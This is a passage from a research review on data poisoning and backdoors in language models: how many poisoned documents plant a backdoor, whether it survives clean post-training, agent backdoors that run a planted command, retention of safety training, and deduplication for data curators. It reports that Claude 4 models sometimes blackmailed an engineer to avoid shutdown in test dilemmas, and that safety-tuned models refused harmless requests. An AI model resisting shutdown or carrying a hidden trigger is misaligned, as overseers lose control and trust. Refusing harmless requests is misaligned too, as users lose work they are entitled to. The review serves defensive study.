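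### An experiment that could separate the causes

No published experiment varies exposure count, rate, spacing and model size separately. The main difficulty is that when exposures are spread evenly over a corpus, the average gap between them is the inverse of the rate, so changing the rate also changes the spacing. Zuo and colleagues point out that ordinary shuffling gives no control over the interval between exposures. An experimenter would have to place them deliberately.

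| Arrangement | Training tokens | Exposures | Exposures per billion tokens | Average gap in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Short run | 10 billion | 100 | 10 | 100 million |
| B. 40 billion clean tokens, then the same as A | 50 billion | 100 | 2 | 100 million |
| C. Spread over a long run | 50 billion | 100 | 2 | 500 million |
| D. Spread over a long run, with more copies | 50 billion | 500 | 10 | 100 million |

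B and C have the same count and the same rate, so a difference in their results would show the effect of spacing. A and B differ only in the clean data that comes first, which lowers the overall rate. A and D have the same rate and spacing but different counts. A and C differ by ordinary dilution.

Existing evidence doesn't settle how A and B would compare. Souly and colleagues found that versions of Pythia with very different amounts of earlier pretraining learned a backdoor equally fast. But when they put all the poisoned examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack needed more of them after about 10,000 clean examples than after about 1,000, and they had no good explanation for the difference.

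The experimenter could also vary model size by running all four arrangements on models with 500 million and 2.5 billion parameters. The short run is compute-optimal for the smaller model, and the long run is compute-optimal for the larger one. Comparing the smaller model's short run with the larger model's long run would reproduce the conditions of Souly and colleagues, where the model grows with the data. Comparing the short and long runs of one model would reproduce the conditions of Wei and colleagues.

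One long run could contain B, C and D, with a different trigger for each. Clarke and colleagues taught a single model five triggers at once, and Wei and colleagues found little interference between their inserted texts. Some triggers should never appear in training, to test whether the planted behaviour spreads to them. With three random seeds, the experiment would need 12 training runs. Computing power is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so all 12 runs would take about a sixth as much as one of Souly and colleagues' largest runs.

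The same runs could also compare three kinds of inserted material: exact copies of a text, different texts that share a trigger, and different texts whose trigger also appears in clean documents with ordinary continuations. The planted behaviour can be harmless, such as a change of language. The number of insertions should range from about 4 to 500, with several values between 100 and 250, where Souly and colleagues found the backdoor threshold. The learning rate should stay constant, and the last exposure should always come at the same distance from the end of training, because both affect forgetting. The experimenter should measure the probability of the planted response as well as how often it appears, since the probability can reveal a weak backdoor that never appears in the model's answers.

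## Do backdoors survive later clean training?

Backdoors often survive later training on clean data, especially if that data never contains the trigger. Some fade, and training on a few hundred examples that pair the trigger with normal behaviour can remove a backdoor quickly. Survival matters most for poison in pretraining data, because developers nearly always follow pretraining with post-training on more carefully chosen data.

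### Early experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave only when a trigger was present. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. The team then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Backdoors could survive all of these methods, and they were most persistent in the largest models.

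According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues' work on dilution suggests a possible reason. Test prompts that resemble the trigger without containing it may act like clean examples that resemble poisoned ones, teaching the model exactly which feature triggers the backdoor.

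Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison scattered through pretraining data would also last. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe conversations and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training).

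The outcome depended on the planted behaviour. A backdoor that produced gibberish worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after post-training. Another made models repeat the private instructions in their prompts, and in models with more than a billion parameters it revealed more of that text than a hand-written attack extracted from clean models. Poisoned data that favoured one product over another, or a false fact over a true one, also left a consistent bias, and it needed no trigger.

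The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often into incoherent text, so some trace of the poison remained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to write a coherent harmful answer. They also had no attack rates from before post-training for most of the behaviours, because a model that has only been pretrained can't hold a proper conversation. It is therefore unclear how strong this backdoor was before safety training.

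The team repeated the gibberish experiment with less poisoned data. The backdoor was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%. At 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens, it still survived post-training in the limited sense that the poisoned models differed measurably from clean ones.

### From pretraining to a working agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues ran a harder test, with a backdoor that made an agent run a planted command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens for one epoch. The main poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 500,000 poisoned documents, which varied widely in subject and style. The study compared two ways of writing these documents, and the results below are for the more effective one.

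One trigger was a rare string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, and the other was a type of ordinary text that a user's request might contain. Every model then went through clean post-training to become a command-line agent, which carries out requests by typing commands. The post-training began with five epochs of fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, or about 11,000 gradient steps, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

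The team tested each agent on about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger and let it try each request 32 times. They counted a request as a successful attack if at least one of the 32 attempts contained the planted command, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

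| Parameters | Ordinary-text trigger, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Ordinary-text trigger, single attempt | Rare-string trigger, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Rare-string trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

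The 92.7% therefore doesn't mean that the agent ran the command nine times out of ten. On a single attempt it did so about half the time. For the rare string, the two measures also show that the backdoor worked on a minority of requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, the share with at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The measured share was only 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on those requests, where about 17% of attempts succeeded.

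Clean models never produced the command, so the poisoned data caused these results. Without the trigger, the post-trained poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer checking for lost ability would have found nothing wrong.

All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text and poison, so a larger corpus can't explain the increase with size. The difference between the triggers is harder to interpret. The ordinary-text trigger appeared in requests for setup work, where the planted command was more natural to run, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks. This difference in requests may account for part of the gap.

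The backdoor attack succeeded more often after post-training. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-text trigger, it succeeded on an average of 30.2% of requests straight after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning. The team thinks this happened because the models first had to learn the format of a conversation with an agent. A low attack success rate straight after pretraining therefore doesn't rule out a high one after fine-tuning.

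The rate then stayed almost the same, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. This is limited evidence of durability, because preference training lasted only about 220 steps at a very low learning rate and the reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks.

### What happened with fewer poisoned documents?

Hu and colleagues also reduced the number of poisoned documents for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, with one run per setting. With 32 attempts, the success rate was 20.0% for the full 500,000 documents, 0.8% for 50,000 and 1.4% for 2,500. With a single attempt, the rates were 4.0%, 0.04% and 0.07%.

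The backdoor had become very weak but hadn't quite disappeared, since the same requests without the trigger never produced the command. The corpus stayed the same size, so these runs can't separate the effect of the count from that of the rate.

Another set of runs trained each model on its own compute-optimal corpus. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate for the rare string was 0.6% for the smallest model, trained on 15 billion tokens, and 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion. The comparable run for the largest model, on 100 billion tokens, gave 0.8%. The same number of poisoned documents had a much larger effect on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the smallest or largest.

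The 20.8% is also higher than the result of any of the three runs in which a model of that size saw ten times as many poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens. Dilution or chance could explain part of this difference. Because results vary this much between runs, a single run per setting can't establish how many documents an agent backdoor needs.

### Why might clean training leave a backdoor in place?

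A gradient step changes only parameters that affect the loss on the current batch. A batch without the trigger may contain almost no information about how the model should respond to it.

The program with two weights from the discussion of dilution shows this exactly. With *t* and *g* again as the weights on the task and the trigger, its error on an example of the task with the correct answer *y* is

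(*y* − *t* − *gz*)²

where *z* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The gradient for the trigger weight is

−2*z* × (*y* − *t* − *gz*)

Without the trigger, *z* is 0, so the gradient for *g* is also 0. Training on a million clean examples would change *t* but not *g*, unless weight decay shrank *g*.

A language model has no parameter that serves only the trigger, so clean training can still disturb a backdoor indirectly. For a small step,

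change in backdoor loss ≈ −*η* × (*G*_clean · *G*_backdoor)

Here *η* is the learning rate, and the backdoor loss is the loss on the planted responses. The two *G*s are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. If the gradients are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients conflict and can strengthen it if they agree.

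Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that this agreement matters. An ordinary backdoor, whose gradient had a similarity of 0.20 to the clean one on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from a 100% success rate to 70% after fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task. A backdoor with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. But by the formula, even 0.20 should have helped the backdoor a little, so the similarity the team measured, which covered only the model's final layer, can't fully explain the results.

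The argument may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' four behaviours fared differently. Safety training contains many harmful requests followed by safe answers. These requests differ from poisoned ones only in lacking the trigger, so their gradients should often conflict with a backdoor for harmful compliance. Ordinary conversations conflict much less with a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after an unfamiliar phrase. Safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, though, since some of those in Hubinger and colleagues' study survived it.

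### When do backdoors fade?

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that clean training nearly removed a backdoor even though it never included the trigger. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. For a similar backdoor planted with fewer examples, clean preference training brought the success rate close to zero at every model size, as did clean reinforcement learning with a reward model (a second model that scores the answers).

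However, clean training did not always remove the backdoor. Poisoning 5% of the data for the reward model and the reinforcement learning had almost no effect by itself, but it revived the earlier backdoor in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the clean training had deactivated the backdoor instead of eliminating it. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, a round of clean preference training before the later poisoning largely prevented the revival, so some kinds of clean training seem to remove more of the backdoor than others.

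Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, use the word absorption for the fading of a backdoor under honest updates. They consider a model whose owner lets many participants train it in turn, some of them malicious. Suppose that a working backdoor becomes too weak after *m* honest steps in a row, and that any malicious step restores it fully. If a step is honest with probability *q* and malicious with probability *p*, the expected time until the backdoor fades is

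expected steps = (1 − *q*ᵐ) ÷ (*p* × *q*ᵐ)

A test of the theory on a small image classifier gave fitted values of two malicious steps to install the backdoor and 28 honest steps in a row to bring its success rate below 50%. If 1% of steps are malicious, the formula gives an expected time of about 33 steps to complete such a run. If half are malicious, the expected time is more than 500 million steps, because runs of 28 honest steps are so rare.

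With half the participants malicious, the attack success rate at the end of the experiment was 99.5%. It was 7.2% when the owner also checked 10% of the steps and chose participants less often after catching them. Honest updates could weaken the backdoor only after the checks had reduced the amount of new poison.

A backdoor that takes two steps to install in a small classifier may be much shallower than one that builds up over a whole pretraining run, so we can't infer anything about language models from the 28 steps. But Souly and colleagues found that backdoors in language models also weaken gradually during training on clean data, much as memorization of inserted texts does.

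### Training on the trigger with normal behaviour

Clean training supplies the missing gradient once it includes the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compared clean training with and without the trigger. They planted up to eight backdoors in open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models switch language, change tone, write in capitals or lower case, or produce a fixed sentence. For each backdoor, they poisoned 1% of the examples over 50 steps, or about 500 examples.

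They then trained copies of each poisoned model for 20 more steps on ordinary web text. The control copy's text contained no triggers, while 1% of the texts for each other copy, about 200 in total, contained one backdoor's trigger followed by the text's normal continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control training left the backdoors as strong as before, but the 200 examples suppressed the backdoor they targeted. The control covered only about 84 million tokens, so it doesn't rule out that backdoors fade slowly over billions of tokens.

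Agents respond similarly. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter agents on requests that contained a known trigger but led to harmless behaviour. This removed the planted action completely in 37 of 40 runs and left it in only 1% or 2% of tests in the other three. But removing the action doesn't necessarily remove the association. Some of the agents still recognized the trigger every time, and had learned to announce that they had seen it and then decline to act on it.

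A developer usually doesn't know an attacker's trigger, so both teams tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes others. Bouger and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B against the backdoor that made it switch to German, or against the ones that changed the case of letters, also suppressed the one that made it switch to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived training against other backdoors. All the planted triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the model may simply have learned to ignore such phrases.

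Huang, Puri and colleagues used more varied triggers, such as a location or the language of the request. They planted a second backdoor in an already poisoned agent, then removed the second one through further training. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of experiments, but in some of the others the original trigger began to set off the new action. When they removed the second backdoor by training the agent simply to do the user's task, the original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases. When they instead trained the agent to announce the trigger and decline, the original attack's success rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

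The original backdoors in those agents came from fine-tuning. Bouger and colleagues also tested Gaperon, a family of open models whose developers had planted two language-switching backdoors during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either backdoor also removed the other. Neither team tried the method on a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining, which made an agent take actions.

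## Are rare safety examples retained?

A few hundred safety demonstrations can make a model much less likely to help with harmful requests, at least right after training. There is much less evidence that this effect lasts. For a safety example to be useful, the model has to learn the demonstrated case, apply the lesson to cases the examples don't cover, and keep doing so after further training. Most experiments measure only one or two of these.

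### How many safety examples does a model need?

In 2023, many open models could follow instructions but had no safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many demonstrations it would take to make such models safer. They fine-tuned 7- and 13-billion-parameter models for up to four epochs on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones paired with safe answers (mostly refusals).

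Without the safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 hand-checked malicious instructions. Its answers became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. Simple backdoors took only about 30 to 90 poisoned examples in fine-tuning, but an agent backdoor took about as many examples as the safety training did. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and criteria. Every run in the safety experiment used the same amount of ordinary data, so the experiment can't show whether the number of safety examples or their share of the data mattered.

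The safety training carried over imperfectly to new wordings. The model obeyed harmful instructions more often when the harmful requests in its safety training were questions ("How do I…?") than when they were instructions ("Write a guide to…").

With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, such as one about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such harmless requests. That would fit with Clarke and colleagues' work on backdoors, which found that similar examples without the trigger taught the model which feature mattered.

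### How easily does later training remove refusals?

Bianchi and colleagues tested their models straight after training, so their results don't show whether the refusals would last. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models that already had extensive safety training. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

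| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (depends on the system prompt) | 1.8–5.5% | 0.3–0.6% |
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 23.9% | 12.1% |

Five gradient steps, each on a batch of all ten harmful examples, undid much of the Llama model's safety training. Training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions, also weakened refusals. High learning rates and small batches generally made the damage worse, but extra epochs didn't consistently do so.

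Mixing refusals into the new data only partly solved the problem. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

These models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer. If so, later training could undo a refusal just by changing how the model tends to begin its answers.

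### Which examples does a model forget first?

Safe behaviour isn't always the first to go. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a mixture of unsafe examples, safe examples and ordinary tasks, then trained them further on safe examples alone. They measured forgetting by comparing the model's answers with the answers in the first training set:

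forgetting = word overlap before the safe training − word overlap after it

LLaMA 7B forgot the unsafe examples faster and more completely than the safe examples or the ordinary tasks. This was true for social bias, toxic language and harmful advice. The difference was smaller in smaller models and absent in the smallest, which had 334 million parameters.

The difference also disappeared when the later safe examples concerned another kind of harm, and the model forgot unsafe examples and ordinary tasks at about the same pace. So unsafe examples are probably not inherently easier to forget. In the main experiment, the later training contradicted the unsafe examples and rehearsed the safe ones, whereas in Qi and colleagues' attack with harmful examples, it contradicted the refusals.

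The forgetting was also easily reversed. Zhao and colleagues alternated 2,000 training steps on data that included biased examples with 2,000 on unbiased data. The bias returned as soon as the biased data did, and it grew stronger over several rounds. The safe behaviour also came back quickly in each round of safe training. Contradictory training seems to have switched the model between the two behaviours without erasing either.

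The timing of the safe examples also mattered. Training on toxic examples raised LLaMA's toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixing extra safe examples into the same data lowered the score only to 0.43, whereas training on safe examples afterwards lowered it to 0.05. However, the later safety training also reduced the model's score on the ordinary task from 76.6 to 68.1.

### Does safety data last longer if it comes in pretraining?

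If refusals learned in post-training are easy to remove, developers could try teaching safety earlier. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rewrote harmful web text to explain why the content was harmful. One version turned a text into a conversation between a parent and a child about a sensitive topic. The method also added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and tags that mark harmful text. According to Sam and colleagues, this made models considerably more likely to stay safe after ordinary fine-tuning.

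Sam and colleagues then tested when to introduce this material. They pretrained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One received the material from the start, one after 20% of training, one after 60%, and one never. Until the material was introduced, the models trained only on text rated as safe. All four later received the same post-training, which included refusals, and then one epoch of fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

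With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before the mathematics training, and the one that started at 20% was the safest afterwards. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining, so removing harmful text did not replace teaching the model how to respond to it.

The total amount of safety material can't explain these results. The model that received it from the start trained on 600 billion tokens of the modified mixture, while the one that started 20% of the way through pretraining trained on 480 billion and did better. Recency can't explain them either, because all three models that received the material kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model absorbs safety lessons more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, but they didn't test this.

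The best starting point also depended on how the model generated text. One method discards possible continuations when the model predicts that a harmful-content tag is coming. With this method, the model trained on the tags from the start was usually the safest.

This is useful evidence about timing but not about *rare* examples, because the safety material was a regular part of the training mixture. The reported uncertainty comes from sampling each model's answers several times, and there was apparently only one pretraining run for each starting point, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

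*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about AI behaviour to an ordinary pretraining mixture to change what models expect an AI to be like. The models went into post-training with better tendencies, and their general abilities hardly changed.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models between pretraining and fine-tuning on documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on which principles their documents described. The effect of a safety demonstration therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as the number of exposures.

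### Which safety training generalizes?

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour apparently depended on the name, much as a backdoor depends on a trigger.

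The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
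| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row shows only a small improvement, even though the dataset contained about 10,000 examples of the right action in situations very close to the test. Adding the reasons for the action helped far more. The advice data worked as well as a dataset about similar dilemmas that was 28 times its size, even though the AI in the advice data was only talking to a user.

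The quality of the answers mattered too. Claude drafted each answer in the advice data, then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect unless their quality is also considered.

The advice data also produced the best overall result on a broader set of automated tests, where training on similar dilemmas was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

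Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. A large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, so they had not merely memorized the text. (The amount of training data varied between these models, which could explain part of the correlation.)

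The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was an easy test of retention because the tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the three dilemmas. This suggests that the benefits can survive full post-training, but Anthropic also changed other parts of the training.

Researchers still disagree about how well safety training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception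 and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The result can also depend on the model. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI study that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness. One open model improved broadly, including in areas outside its training, but others improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

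Generalization is clearly possible, but a developer can't assume it from good results on the demonstrated cases. Qi and colleagues weakened refusals that had originally covered many kinds of harmful request, so generalization doesn't guarantee retention either.

### Are backdoors more durable than safety behaviours?

There is a plausible reason to expect backdoors to last longer. Ordinary data seldom contradicts a backdoor, while a safety behaviour has to cover many situations and compete with training that rewards helpfulness. A small model of refusal shows how this could work:

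refusal score = *h* × *x* − *c* − *g* × *z*

Here *x* is 1 if the request is harmful, and *z* is 1 if it contains a trigger. Each is otherwise 0. The weight *h* represents the safety training, *c* a general tendency to comply, and *g* a backdoor that makes the model comply. The model refuses when the score is above zero.

Suppose *h* is 3, *c* is 1 and *g* is 4. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on helpful answers to ordinary requests, *c* rises, say to 3.5, but *h* and *g* don't change because *x* and *z* are 0 in every example.

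| Request | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1 (complies) | −3.5 (complies) |
| Harmful | 2 (refuses) | −0.5 (complies) |
| Harmful, with the trigger | −2 (complies) | −4.5 (complies) |

The refusal disappears even though no training example contradicted it, while the backdoor gets stronger. But the same fine-tuning would weaken a backdoor that made the model *refuse* ordinary requests. This suggests that a behaviour's durability depends on whether later training pushes the model towards or away from it, as well as on whether the behaviour has a distinctive cue.

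Qi and colleagues come close to comparing the two kinds of behaviour at equal counts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals. When the harmful examples had no trigger, the model gave the worst kind of answer to 23.0% of harmful requests. In a separate run with a trigger added to the harmful examples, the rate was 63.3% when requests included the trigger and 4.2% when they didn't. The trigger allowed the model to learn both behaviours, which would otherwise have competed.

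This comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-3.5 Turbo already had extensive safety training. The 100 refusals reinforced an old behaviour, while the 100 harmful examples had to teach a new one. The team also tested the model right after training it on these examples, so the result doesn't show which behaviour would last longer.

Evidence that a *few* poisoned examples have a lasting effect is also limited. Hu and colleagues used many thousands of poisoned documents to create lasting agent backdoors. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor with few examples, but clean preference training nearly removed it.

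Different standards of success can also exaggerate the contrast. After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 still avoided the worst score on 83.9% of harmful requests. Several backdoor studies would count a planted behaviour that appeared that often as a success, whereas a safety team would call the same result a failure. (Some of the 83.9% were probably still partly harmful, so the true refusal rate was lower.)

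A fairer experiment would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the behaviour. Researchers could start with a model that refuses about half of harmful requests, and train four copies on equal numbers of examples. One copy would learn to refuse all harmful requests, and another to comply with them all. The other two would learn the same behaviours, but only when a trigger was present. Researchers would then give all four the same ordinary fine-tuning and test them regularly during it. If triggers make behaviours durable, both triggered behaviours should last longer than the untriggered ones. If the direction of later training matters more, compliance should outlast refusal with or without a trigger.

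## What should curators of training data do?

Curators need to combine several measures, because each one misses some kind of rare item. Removing duplicates reduces how much private and copyrighted text a model recites, but it hardly affects poisoned documents that are all worded differently. Filtering text and checking its source make an attack harder but not impossible. Most of these measures also remove some rare text that curators would want to keep.

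### Removing duplicates

Exact deduplication deletes identical documents or identical stretches of text, often of 50 tokens or more. Near-duplicate methods compare documents by the short word sequences they share. The most common method, MinHash, reduces each document to a small set of numbers that a program can use to estimate the overlap with little computation.

The evidence for deduplication is strongest for recitation. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text copied about a tenth as much of their training data as models trained on the original text. Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication helps less with the most repeated passages, probably because near-copies remain.

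Removing documents that overlapped heavily with others halved the SlimPajama corpus, but Shilov and colleagues still found over 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 exact copies each. They estimated what would happen if a curator also deleted identical 50-token stretches, using a sample of sequences with about 1,000 copies each. On average, about 2,500 near-copies per sequence, each within 20 edits of the original, would remain. If each near-copy adds at least 0.3 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, as their experiments suggest, together they have the effect of at least 750 exact copies. Matching shorter stretches, such as 20 tokens, would catch more near-copies, but it would also delete useful text and leave gaps in documents.

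Deduplication is much weaker against backdoors. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents all had different texts, so a search for repeated text would find few matches. Some curators also remove documents with similar meanings, but documents on many subjects that each mention the same rule in passing would still look different.

### What heavy deduplication loses

A passage with only a few copies is often worth keeping. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) inspected repeated text by hand in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They found that passages with many copies were mostly menus, licences and advertisements, while those with few copies included quotations and ordinary paragraphs.

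The team then trained 30-billion-parameter models on differently deduplicated versions of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Every model trained on 295 billion tokens. Natural Questions is a test of factual knowledge.

| Deduplication | Tokens left | Natural Questions | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.28 trillion | 25.9% | 51.9% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 1.01 trillion | 27.7% | 51.5% |
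| Same, then one copy kept of each repeated chunk | 0.80 trillion | 24.3% | 52.1% |
| Same, but more copies kept of rarer and shorter chunks | 0.91 trillion | 28.1% | 52.9% |

Keeping a single copy of everything gave the worst factual score. On TriviaQA, the other knowledge test, it scored only 1.5 points below the more flexible rule, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

For a chunk of *L* characters (up to 512) with *C* copies, the flexible rule keeps

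copies kept = 1 + (*g* − 1) × (1 − *L*/512), rounded up, where *g* = *C* × 0.97^(*C*−1)

and never fewer than one. A 100-character chunk with 4 copies keeps all 4, one with 33 copies keeps 11, and one with 200 copies keeps 1. This suits general knowledge but not privacy, because a line containing someone's address could also keep all four of its copies. Curators who use such a rule need a stricter one for personal details, and the tools that find personal details are imperfect.

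Another compromise leaves repeated pages that curators can easily overlook. FineWeb, the larger corpus behind FineWeb-Edu, comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes repeated snapshots of the web. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each snapshot, because removing them across the whole corpus produced worse models. When the study's team kept only the latest version of each web address in its collection of state media articles, the English part shrank from 79 million articles to 21 million, so the average article had appeared nearly four times. A planted page that stayed online could gain copies in the same way.

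Combining datasets adds more duplicates. Deduplicating the training data for *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a small model for phones and similar devices, removed 11.6% of the tokens. Most of the duplicates came from overlap between datasets made from Common Crawl.

Some curators use duplication as a sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025) deduplicates its text and then repeats some documents according to how many duplicates they had. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) treats a document's presence in several independently filtered datasets as evidence of quality. Either method could also give extra exposures to planted text that has spread widely.

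### Epoch limits and source weights

Developers often repeat a source they consider especially good, such as an encyclopedia, more often than the rest of the corpus. This also repeats anything planted in it:

exposure count = copies in the source × repeats of the source per epoch × epochs

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer builds each epoch from 980 billion tokens of web text, used once, and 5 billion tokens from an encyclopedia, used four times, for a total of a trillion tokens. An attacker has planted 60 documents in one of the two sources.

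| Location of the 60 documents | Exposures after 1 epoch | Exposures after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 60 | 120 |
| Encyclopedia | 240 | 480 |

Repeating the encyclopedia also quadruples the poisoned share of the training data, whereas extra epochs over the whole corpus leave that share unchanged. Deduplication can't prevent this because the developer adds the repeats afterwards. The 240 exposures might not create a backdoor, since 60 documents shown four times probably have less effect than 240 different ones.

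Repeating data less would reduce both memorization and the risk from poisoned data, but developers would get less from their best text, and Chudnovsky and colleagues write that developers have already exhausted the high-quality public supply. The usual epoch limits are based on held-out loss, and no one has established a limit that prevents backdoors. A curator could instead keep a source's high weight but repeat only the parts that have had time for review, such as older versions of encyclopedia articles.

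### Putting less trusted data early

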